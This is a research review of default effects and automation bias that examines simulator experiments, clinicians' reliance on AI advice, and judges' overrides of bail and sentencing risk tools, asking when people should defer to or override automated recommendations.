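The fourth study was preregistered and had 637 participants from across the United States. With unlimited time, 66% donated when donation was the default and 64% when it was not. With two seconds to decide, the default effect was 46 percentage points among people who knew about the time limit and 65 among those who did not. White and colleagues suggest that the people who knew were correcting for the default's influence.

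The default kept some advantage when people had longer to decide. In the third experiment, its advantage with unlimited time was 17 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. When White and colleagues pooled these results with their other studies, for a total of 2,359 people, the default had an advantage of 10 points with longer decision times, compared with 45 points under the two-second limit. Their conclusion that the advantage was "trivial or nonexistent" when people had longer is therefore too strong.

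Participants with unlimited time also took only about six seconds on average in the second and third experiments. In the second light-bulb experiment, people took 43 seconds on average, and the default effect was still about 23 points. The faster half kept the default 57% of the time and the slower half 62%, so people who took longer were no less likely to keep it. White and colleagues reply that nobody in that experiment decided quickly enough to test their idea. Even so, the light-bulb results show that a default effect can persist when people take much longer than six seconds.

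The two-second limit may also have had an effect because people ran out of time, rather than because they decided differently. In the third experiment, people under the limit took two seconds on average, which suggests that many of them ran out of time and had the default recorded for them, although participants did not report feeling less able to respond. An operator who runs out of time can let a bad default go through in the same way, and better judgment would not prevent it.

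People do not necessarily use extra time to reconsider a default. White and colleagues list ten earlier studies, and all three that involved quick decisions found a default effect. Only two of the seven that allowed more time found one, but one of those two was Madrian and Shea's study of pensions, where employees had months to reconsider. In another of the seven, on vaccinating boys against the human papillomavirus, 75% of parents agreed to vaccination when the default was not to vaccinate, but only 52% agreed when the default was to vaccinate. The studies differ in many ways besides time, so they are weak evidence about deadlines.

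### When keeping the default is sensible

A default can carry information that the person deciding lacks, which is a good reason to give it weight but not always a good reason to leave it in place. Suppose the chemical plant's program is right 95% of the time, the operator's own reading of the thermometers is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the probability that the program is wrong is (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 17%. The operator should still believe that the program is probably right, but she should cut the feed because 17% is well above the 5% override threshold from the earlier example.

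Not checking can also be sensible. If an uncorrected error loses nineteen hours of production, a check that always finds the error saves about 23 minutes on average when the program is wrong 2% of the time, but only about one minute when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. If a minute of the operator's time is worth a minute of production, a five-minute check is worthwhile only in the first case. A check that finds only half the errors saves half as much production time.

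This reasoning explains several of the findings. It makes sense to follow a default set by somebody who knows more, and to avoid one set by somebody untrustworthy. Few people would think hard about ten cents, and nobody can investigate much in two seconds. Even avoiding regret may be rational for the person who would feel it, although that benefit would not extend to the plant.

Other findings don't fit these explanations. In the tennis experiment, the preset answer gave no useful information and was easy to reject, yet people leaned towards it and made more mistakes when they accepted it. Ritov and Baron's participants preferred inaction even when it brought about a change, so they weren't just trusting an arrangement that already worked. The order in which people listed reasons for choosing each of two light bulbs affected their choice, though it had no bearing on which bulb was better.

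Dinner and colleagues point out that the right remedy depends on why people keep the default. If switching takes too much effort, a designer should make it easier. If people mistake the default for a recommendation, the designer should say that it isn't one. The table matches remedies to causes in the same way for supervised automation. These remedies are inferred from the causes, and only trials with operators can show whether they work.

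| Why the default stays in place | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|
| Switching takes effort | Make overriding as quick and easy as accepting |
| The default looks like advice | Say who or what chose it, and what information that choice left out |
| Reasons for the default come to mind first | Ask for the reasons against it first |
| Harm from acting seems worse than harm from not acting | Show the expected harm of both choices side by side |
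| People expect to regret acting more | Agree in advance which signs justify an override |
| The evidence is ambiguous | Supply better evidence, or a second opinion |
| Time runs out | Allow more time, or make the safer option the default |
| The default is probably right and checking costs more than it saves | Leave it in place, and save checks for cases where an error is likelier or costlier |

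## Do people who supervise automation defer in the same way?

People who supervise automation often follow it when it is wrong, but the default effect explains little of this. In the simulator study that recorded what people checked, nearly all of those who followed a wrong diagnosis had either skipped some of the readings that contradicted it or opened them without taking in what they showed. Following the automation also meant pressing a button, so a preference for doing nothing can't explain why people followed it.

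### Errors in a simulated cockpit

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it more fully. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press, while the other half had only the map and the gauges.

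The flights contained 100 events. The aid gave the right instruction for 88 of them, stayed silent for six, and for the other six gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always accurate, so a student who saw a conflict had no good reason to believe the aid.

In this research, an *omission error* is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid didn't flag it. A *commission error* is following the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error doesn't have to involve omission bias, since a person who never noticed the problem hasn't weighed acting against not acting.

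| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 where the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | (no aid to follow) |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The 3% understates the students' errors, because Skitka counted any button press, even the wrong one, as noticing the event. The same students got about 18% of the 88 ordinary events wrong. But she scored both groups the same way, so the comparison between 41% and 3% is fair.

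The aid still improved the students' performance overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about six fewer when it failed. On these figures, the aid was worth having unless a mistake on an event where it failed was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary event, which could easily be true in a real cockpit.

Every student in this experiment faced the same default, which was that no response went in unless they pressed a button. Students without the aid missed almost none of the six events, so the default alone can't explain why students with the aid missed 41% of them. They missed more because they had an aid that usually alerted them. Commission errors are even less like a default effect, because a student had to press a button to make one. They are more like carelessly approving an AI agent's requests than like failing to change a pension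 contribution.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made a detectable difference. Explaining the two kinds of error during training reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors.

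Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the automation contributed. But in a separate study that Aviation Today cites, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those using paper checklists.

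### Looking without seeing

The cockpit experiments did not show whether people who followed the aid had looked at the other instruments. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulation that recorded this. In it, 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a space capsule. When an alarm lit up, they had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Each instrument reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds.

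Fourteen students worked without an aid, and three other groups of 14 each used a different version of it. One version only named the fault, another also listed what to do about it, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers warned everyone with an aid that it was imperfect and that they should check it.

After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students without one identified the fault correctly. The researchers had expected more errors with more automation, but the three aided groups of 14 made six, seven and five errors, with the fewest in the most automated group. The groups were so small that only a very large difference would have been detectable. Earlier in the experiment, students using the most automated version skipped more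 steps of the most complicated checks, as the researchers had expected.

Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings conflicted with the diagnosis, while those who missed it went through them at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some students looked at the readings without taking in what they showed.

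A second experiment tested this with 88 students, all using the most automated version. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about the readings. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six hadn't opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but couldn't correctly report what they showed, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

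Knowing deference may be more common than one case in 11. Students answered the questions after making their decision, so a student could have noticed the low flow, explained it away and then remembered it as normal. With so few people, the result is also compatible with a true share as high as about 40%.

Seeing the aid fail affected students more than a run of successes did. Half of the 88 students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Only two of those 44 followed its later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. Among students who saw no early mistake, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and three of 22 after 20, so a longer run of successes did not make errors more likely. Students who saw the early mistake needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their trust in the aid, but even then they kept checking thoroughly. The whole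 test lasted two hours at most, though, and an operator may go years without seeing a program fail.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of the bias that fit these results fairly well. In *weak automation bias*, a person follows an automated cue, or its absence, without consulting readily available evidence that contradicts it. In *strong automation bias*, the person knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. The operator at the chemical plant would show the weak form if she held the feed without comparing the two thermometers, and the strong form if she saw the six-degree gap, took it as a sign of a hot spot, and still held the feed because the program recommended it.

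Only strong automation bias resembles a refusal to override, because an operator with the weak form doesn't know there is a reason to override. Reassuring her that nobody will blame her for a needless cut wouldn't help, but it might help a colleague who has seen the gap and is afraid to act on it. Alberdi (2009) similarly objected that the word "over-reliance" covers errors with several different causes and can lead organisations to prescribe training for problems that training won't solve.

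Manzey's four students who consulted the evidence but remained unaware of what it showed don't quite fit either definition. For practical purposes they belong with the weak form, since they needed help noticing the contradiction. But they could have followed a rule to open every reading before accepting a recommendation and still missed the contradiction, and they would have looked like careful supervisors in a log of their clicks.

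Strong automation bias is also hard to distinguish from good judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues describe it as an excessive transfer of trust to the machine, but trust is excessive only if the machine is not reliable enough to justify it. An operator should sometimes believe a program over her own instruments if she knows the program is right far more often. This reasoning doesn't justify the students in the cockpit experiment, whose instruments were perfect, but few real operators have perfect instruments.

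One of Jovchevski's examples shows how hard it can be to classify an accident. During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators had accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. This looks like the strong form, but knowing that a system is unreliable isn't evidence that a particular aircraft is friendly, and the operators may have had no other information.

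### Clinicians with wrong advice

Experiments with clinicians confirm that wrong advice from a machine does harm, although most of the experiments don't show whether the clinicians checked the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to the review, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

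The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. These falls overstate the harm, because a right suggestion presumably raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have managed alone. But wrong advice also reduces accuracy when the comparison is with unaided work, which is the fair one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below its level without AI. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

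Experience gave the radiologists some protection, but it doesn't always help. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Experience may teach people to recognise a wrong answer, but also that all is usually well when the system gives no warning. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacent monitoring among both experts and novices when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

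Checking the evidence can mislead people when it appears to support the machine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions before and after seeing advice from a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also rated whether the sources cited with each answer supported it. When no source seemed to support the advice, they resisted 92% of wrong recommendations and adopted 34% of right ones. When a source did seem to support it, those figures were 35% and 77%. Because the physicians' own ratings defined the two groups of answers, the difference may partly reflect how plausible the answers were to begin with.

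When a physician reads a citation, finds that it supports the advice and changes a correct answer, the error comes from the quality of the evidence, not from skipping the check or ignoring contrary evidence. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result among people without specialist knowledge. Participants knew that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and they could research its answers online. After researching the answers, they were more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but there is no obvious reason why their remaining mistakes should be easier to catch with a web search.

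Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that some of the gain on factual questions could have come from participants answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This is a sensible strategy, but it gives no protection on questions where the person knows too little to notice a mistake.

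### Intervening too much

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that encouraging people to change the machine's answer made their decisions worse, which suggests that leaving it in place was not their main error. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict American high-school pupils' percentile ranks in a national mathematics test. For each set of pupils, participants chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the prediction they received, while others could change it first.

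Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change it. Those who could make changes were more confident in their final predictions, but their predictions were less accurate. They missed the pupil's true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 among people who had to submit what they were given, a small but statistically significant difference. Allowing changes could still help in a workplace where people would otherwise reject a model that is much better than they are.

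Participants who could change the prediction saw it already filled in, so it was both the default and a recommendation, and keeping it saved effort. They still changed it 63% of the time, and Sele and Chugunova therefore saw less rubber-stamping than they had feared. They did find slight automation bias, as people who changed a prediction moved it less when it came from the model than when it came from another person.

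Participants were also worse at correcting the predictions with the largest errors. They changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and changed them by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an emergency brake. That is a little harsh, because the participants saw only the nine facts about each pupil that the model had already used. The largest errors probably involved pupils whose results were unusual for their circumstances, and nothing on the screen would have shown which pupils these were. Unlike the plant operator with her second thermometer, the participants had no reason to think that a particular recommendation was wrong.

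Whether professionals with better information choose their overrides more wisely is a separate question, which studies of their actual decisions can help to answer.

### Separating the default from the advice

The tick beside "hold feed" on the plant's form is a default, a piece of advice and a way for the operator to avoid reading the sensors herself. The experiments described so far don't show how much each of these contributes to deference, because Skitka kept the default constant, and Sele and Chugunova had no group that began with a blank form. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments modelled on a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. The experiments varied when participants saw the system's assessment, which changes whether people can avoid forming their own view. But participants pressed one button to confirm the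 assessment or another to modify it, so the experiments didn't vary what would happen if they did nothing.

Skitka came closer with three sets of written scenarios, in which students saw the computer's recommendation and the conflicting gauges side by side and knew how reliable each was, so they didn't have to search for anything. In one, 70 students decided which of an aircraft's two engines to shut down. They averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). The averages in the other two scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor, were −0.01 and 0.04. Some students consistently leaned one way or the other, but there was no general preference for the computer. Skitka took this to mean that commission errors come from failing to check rather than from giving the computer's recommendation extra weight.

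The scenarios also allow a rough test of whether people prefer to do nothing. In the reactor scenario, one source indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed and the other that all was well. Students chose to shut down about 68% of the time, whichever source gave the warning, whereas omission bias would predict that they would usually keep the reactor running.

Skitka called this an action bias, but some of it could be good judgment. Suppose the alarm comes from a source that is right 80% of the time, the all-clear comes from one that is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the probability of overheating was 50% beforehand, it is now about 31%. Shutting down would then be correct if a needless shutdown did less than about 44% as much harm as ignoring a real fault. In a real reactor, where overheating is rare, the probability would be far lower, so operators would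 need stronger evidence before shutting down. Choosing a shutdown on paper is also much easier than ordering a real one.

A proper test would vary the default, the advice and the effort independently. Participants could supervise a simulated plant in which the screen highlights one option, and accepting or rejecting it takes one keypress. To vary the default, the highlighted option would go ahead after 30 seconds of inaction for some participants, the alternative would go ahead for others, and a third group would have to choose before anything happened. To vary the advice, the highlighted option would come either from a program with a known record or from a draw that participants knew was random. To vary the effort, the instrument readings would appear beside the choice for some participants and behind several clicks for others.

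The researchers would plant errors that participants could detect from the readings, and compare how often a wrong option took effect in each group. Comparing the two time-out rules would measure the default effect, comparing the program with the random draw would measure the influence of advice, and comparing visible with hidden readings would show how much effort matters. Logging whether each participant pressed a key or let the time run out would separate people who chose the default from those who were too slow. Questions straight after the decision, like Manzey's, would help to separate people who missed the contradiction from those who noticed it and deferred.

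Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the simulator studies. If each person met only one planted error, as an operator might meet only one serious fault in a year, the experiment would need nearly 390 people in each of the two groups compared, rather than Manzey's 14, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong acceptances from 40% to 50%.

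## How often do professionals override automated recommendations, and are they right to?

American judges often override automated recommendations about bail, and in the city where researchers could best check the results, most judges did worse than the algorithm. The recommendations still changed many decisions. An override rate is a poor measure of an algorithm's influence, because a judge who rejects most of the recommendations she sees may still agree with them more often than she would have without seeing them.

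### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually sets the conditions for release before trial. One common condition is money bail, a sum the defendant must post to get out of jail. In Kentucky in the spring of 2011, a court officer interviewed each person booked into jail, filled in a risk checklist, and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The checklist gave points for factors such as an earlier failure to appear in court. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 to 24 as high. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided within minutes.

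From June 2011, a new state law also recommended that judges not require money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could still require it by giving a reason, even one as short as "flight risk". Because the checklist did not change, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk score behind it. Most studies can't do this, because the score and the recommendation usually arrive together.

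Before the law, 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases ended in what Albright calls lenient bail, meaning release without a money condition. Afterwards the share rose by about 15 percentage points compared with high-risk cases, which carried no recommendation. That is a relative rise of about 50%, but the recommendation may not account for all of it. The law also made officers and judges discuss the risk level, a step that had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to a risk level they would not have heard before.

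Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff between 13 and 14 points. The two groups are much alike, but only those with 13 points or fewer got the recommendation. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cutoff than just above it. Defendants just below also had the milder label "moderate" and were less likely to have a felony conviction, but both differences existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

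Albright estimated how often judges already heard the risk level before the law by using the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that cutoff changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges react to a label in the same way whenever they hear it, they must have heard it in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9) before the law. At the higher cutoff, hearing the label could then change the rate by at most 8.1 points (6.5/0.8), and the law made judges newly hear it in only a fifth of cases. The label can therefore explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, leaving between 4.6 and 6.2 for the recommendation. Since only 16% of defendants just above the higher cutoff got lenient bail, she describes this as a rise of 30% to 40% for marginal cases.

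The range allows for judges who had not been hearing the risk levels, but not for chance variation in the estimates, and Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. Another of her comparisons strengthens the finding. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so a judge would have recognised them as low-risk without the label. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

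### Blame for a visible mistake

Albright's explanation is that following a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge. The public can see that a release was a mistake if the defendant commits a crime, but nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved. When state policy recommended the release, the state takes some of the blame for the crime.

In a slightly simplified form of Albright's model, let *m* be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or commits a crime, and *C* the blame the judge expects if he does. Let *d* be the chance that money bail would keep him in jail, and *K* what it costs the judge to have jailed him. She requires money bail when

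*mC* > *dK*, or equivalently *m* > *dK*/*C*.

Suppose *d* is 50%, *K* is 1 and *C* is 5. The judge then requires money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If the recommendation protects her enough to reduce *C* to 4, the cutoff rises to 12.5%. She now releases defendants whose risk is between 10% and 12.5% without requiring money, although her opinion of their risk hasn't changed. The plant operator's override threshold rose in the same way when her manager complained about lost production.

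Albright supports this account with anecdotes. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and a district attorney then faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a theoretical paper by McLaughlin and Spiess, likewise treats a recommendation as a default action, and departing from it as something that may have a downside for a judge or doctor.

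The Kentucky results are good evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk, but weaker evidence that they work by shielding judges from blame. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, and some may have followed it to avoid that small effort. Others may have felt they should obey the law whatever voters thought, or learned from it how lenient the state wanted them to be. Each of these would also have increased lenient bail for defendants whose risk the judges already knew. One test of the blame account would be whether the recommendation mattered more to judges who were about to face an election.

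The effect is also not strictly a default effect, because the judge had to announce a decision by phone either way.

### Influenced by a recommendation and still rejecting it

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) give a very different impression of the same reform. They report that the median Kentucky judge overrules the "presumptive default" of release without money bail about two thirds of the time, granting it to only 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

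The two findings are compatible because the rise in lenient bail that Albright finds started from a low base. The rate rose 15 points, from 31% to 46%, so judges still required money in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Just below the cutoff for high risk, the rate after the law was about 29% (16% plus 12.7 points), so judges rejected the recommendation in roughly seven out of ten of the cases where Albright finds a 30% to 40% effect.

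Override rates also depend on where the designer puts the cutoff. Albright calculates that a recommendation in line with what judges were already doing would have applied to scores below 4. The legislature set the cutoff at 14, which covered 90% of cases. With a cutoff of 4, judges would probably have overridden far fewer recommendations, but only because the recommendations would have differed little from their existing practice.

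The reform had less effect on who stayed in jail. Stevenson and Doleac report that the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Presumably many defendants who got lenient bail under the reform would otherwise have paid to get out. Within a couple of years the release rate had fallen below its pre-reform level. Albright's data end in June 2013, so her estimate doesn't show how long the influence on judges lasted.

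Judges in Virginia also often overrode sentencing recommendations. A risk tool adopted statewide in 2002 recommended probation or another lighter sentence for low-risk, non-violent offenders. The median judge gave such a sentence to only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for one, and individual judges ranged from around 20% to almost 70%. The overall rate of lighter sentences hardly changed, from 34% to 33%. Some judges may have wanted to follow the recommendation but had no suitable programme nearby, although Stevenson and Doleac note that rates were low even in many of the most populous counties.

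Stevenson and Doleac argue that much of the resistance comes from how judges keep their jobs. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but not notice when she jails someone harmless. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and supported the change, the jail population fell sharply after a reform that included risk assessment. But the reform also included many other changes, so the contrast is only suggestive. If Stevenson and Doleac are right, the recommendations gave judges some of the cover that Albright describes, but not enough to outweigh the fear of releasing someone who then commits a crime.

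### Do the overrides help?

A judge who overrides an algorithm may have information that the algorithm doesn't use. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests whether judges use such information well. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's risk tool recommended release in about 84% of cases and detention in the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

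Because the tool recommended release far more often than detention, these lopsided rates amount to similar numbers of people. Per 1,000 cases, judges detained about 100 people against the tool's recommendation and released 86 against it. Some of the 100 were people the judge was willing to release if they paid bail, since Angelova and colleagues count defendants who can't or don't pay as detained.

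Comparing the results of overrides with the results of compliance would be misleading for two reasons. A judge may override because she weighs the harms differently from the tool's designers and wants to release more or fewer people than they did, which doesn't mean she has misjudged who is risky. Also, nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

Angelova and colleagues deal with the disagreement about harms by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80% of her defendants, they compare her with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agreed with the tool about who was riskier would match this rule exactly, whatever release rate she preferred. If more of the people she releases miss court or get arrested than under the rule, she chose whom to release less well than the tool would have. The law allowed these judges to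 consider only the risk of such misconduct, so the comparison uses the same standard the judges were required to apply.

Angelova and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose that, among defendants below some risk score, one judge releases 80% and 12% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and 13% of those released do. Because of the near-random assignment, the two judges' defendants should be similar, so a straight line through the two results suggests 14% misconduct if everyone in the group were released. The researchers made such estimates using all the judges and many different risk scores. The method depends on this extrapolation, but several ways of doing it gave similar results.

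On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool at the same release rates. With 83% of defendants released, that is about 20 more people committing misconduct per 1,000 cases. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

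The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who were similar on the factors it used, but they differed in how they used information it left out. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

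A court couldn't easily use these results to decide which judges should be free to override. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the accurate ones reliably, and the accurate judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The study also doesn't show that the judges would have done better without the tool, since all of them had seen its recommendations.

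### A randomised trial

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool. They randomly chose the hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received the assessment, and analysed interim data from 1,891 cases. The tool recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

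Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in 75.5% of cases, and judges who had not seen it made the decision it would have recommended in 69.9%, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). When the tool recommended cash bail, judges required it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, they required cash in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11% with it. The total amount of cash bail hardly changed, because the recommendations moved judges in both directions.

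These small shifts may understate the tool's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues randomised cases rather than judges, so a judge who saw the tool's recommendations in some cases could have learned to predict them in others.

| Court | Recommendation | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, median judge (Stevenson and Doleac) | Release without money bail | 63% |
| Virginia, median judge (Stevenson and Doleac) | A sentence lighter than usual | About 60% |
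| Mid-Atlantic city (Angelova and colleagues) | Release | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic city (Angelova and colleagues) | Detain | 54% |
| Dane County (Ben-Michael and colleagues) | Signature bond | 11% |
| Dane County (Ben-Michael and colleagues) | Cash bail | 48% |

The courts define their decisions differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, judges in Kentucky and Virginia resisted recommendations to be more lenient than they had been, while judges in Dane County, where the tool was harsher than they were, resisted its harsh recommendations. This pattern doesn't fit a fixed tendency to defer to machines or to resist them.

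Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between Dane County decisions made with and without the recommendations. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash from a defendant who would have behaved without it, or released a defendant without a deposit who then misbehaved. They couldn't count every error of the first kind, for the same reason as in the mid-Atlantic study. But because they had assigned the recommendations at random, the proportion of defendants who would have behaved was the same, on average, in both groups. That unknown number cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's, so they could measure the difference without knowing either error rate.

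Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that judges would have made more errors if they had followed the tool in every case, at least for missed court dates and new violent crimes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the mid-Atlantic study, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only whether it ranked defendants better than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which favoured cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges deciding alone chose it in 25%.

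Counting errors also treats needless cash bail as just as bad as a release that goes wrong. On that assumption, cash bail is justified only for defendants with a more than 50% chance of misbehaving. Most released defendants behave, so this count puts a tool that often recommends cash bail at a disadvantage, even if it ranks defendants well. The two places also used different tools. The judges in Dane County may therefore have been right to reject many cash bail recommendations, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city were choosing the wrong people to release.

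### Do judges rely on the tools too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal courts and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects, with no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. They cite the many overrides, the trial's null result, and evidence that recommendations lost influence over time. They acknowledge that the review is not systematic, and most of its studies come from the United States. They also report that judges in the trial followed 70% of the recommendations they saw, which is too low because that figure matches the group that had not seen one.

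Their conclusion is reasonable for judges as a group, but frequent overrides don't rule out automation bias in the cases where judges follow the recommendation. A judge who rejects half of the recommendations to detain might accept the other half without reading the file. Unlike the simulator experiments, these court studies didn't plant errors or record what judges read before agreeing, so they can't show how often judges fail to notice a plainly wrong recommendation.

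Unlike the students in the cockpit simulator, who were busy with a second task, a bail judge can give the decision her full attention, though she has little time. She has also set bail many times without the tool and will often have her own view before she considers its advice. An operator in a control room, where a program may run for months without a visible fault, has less reason to form an independent view.

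### Overrides in other professions

Research on hiring and medicine also suggests that many overrides are mistaken. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm made worse hires. They also cite work by Abaluck and colleagues on the treatment of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Most of the doctors' departures from treatment guidelines were not justified by how much the particular patients stood to benefit, and many doctors did no better than chance.

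Another of their examples suggests that overriding a rule may sometimes be right. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less closely than other patients do. Doctors have good reason to choose well for their own families, so some of those departures may reflect real expertise. The guidelines are written rules rather than automated advice, but people using either must decide when a general rule doesn't fit the case.

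### Being seen to follow the machine

Albright's judges could avoid blame by following a recommendation, but people may also reject good advice because they don't want to be seen depending on a machine. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to classify images. After each answer, the worker saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. A personnel specialist would then review the results, and the firm would invite 30% of the workers back at double the pay.

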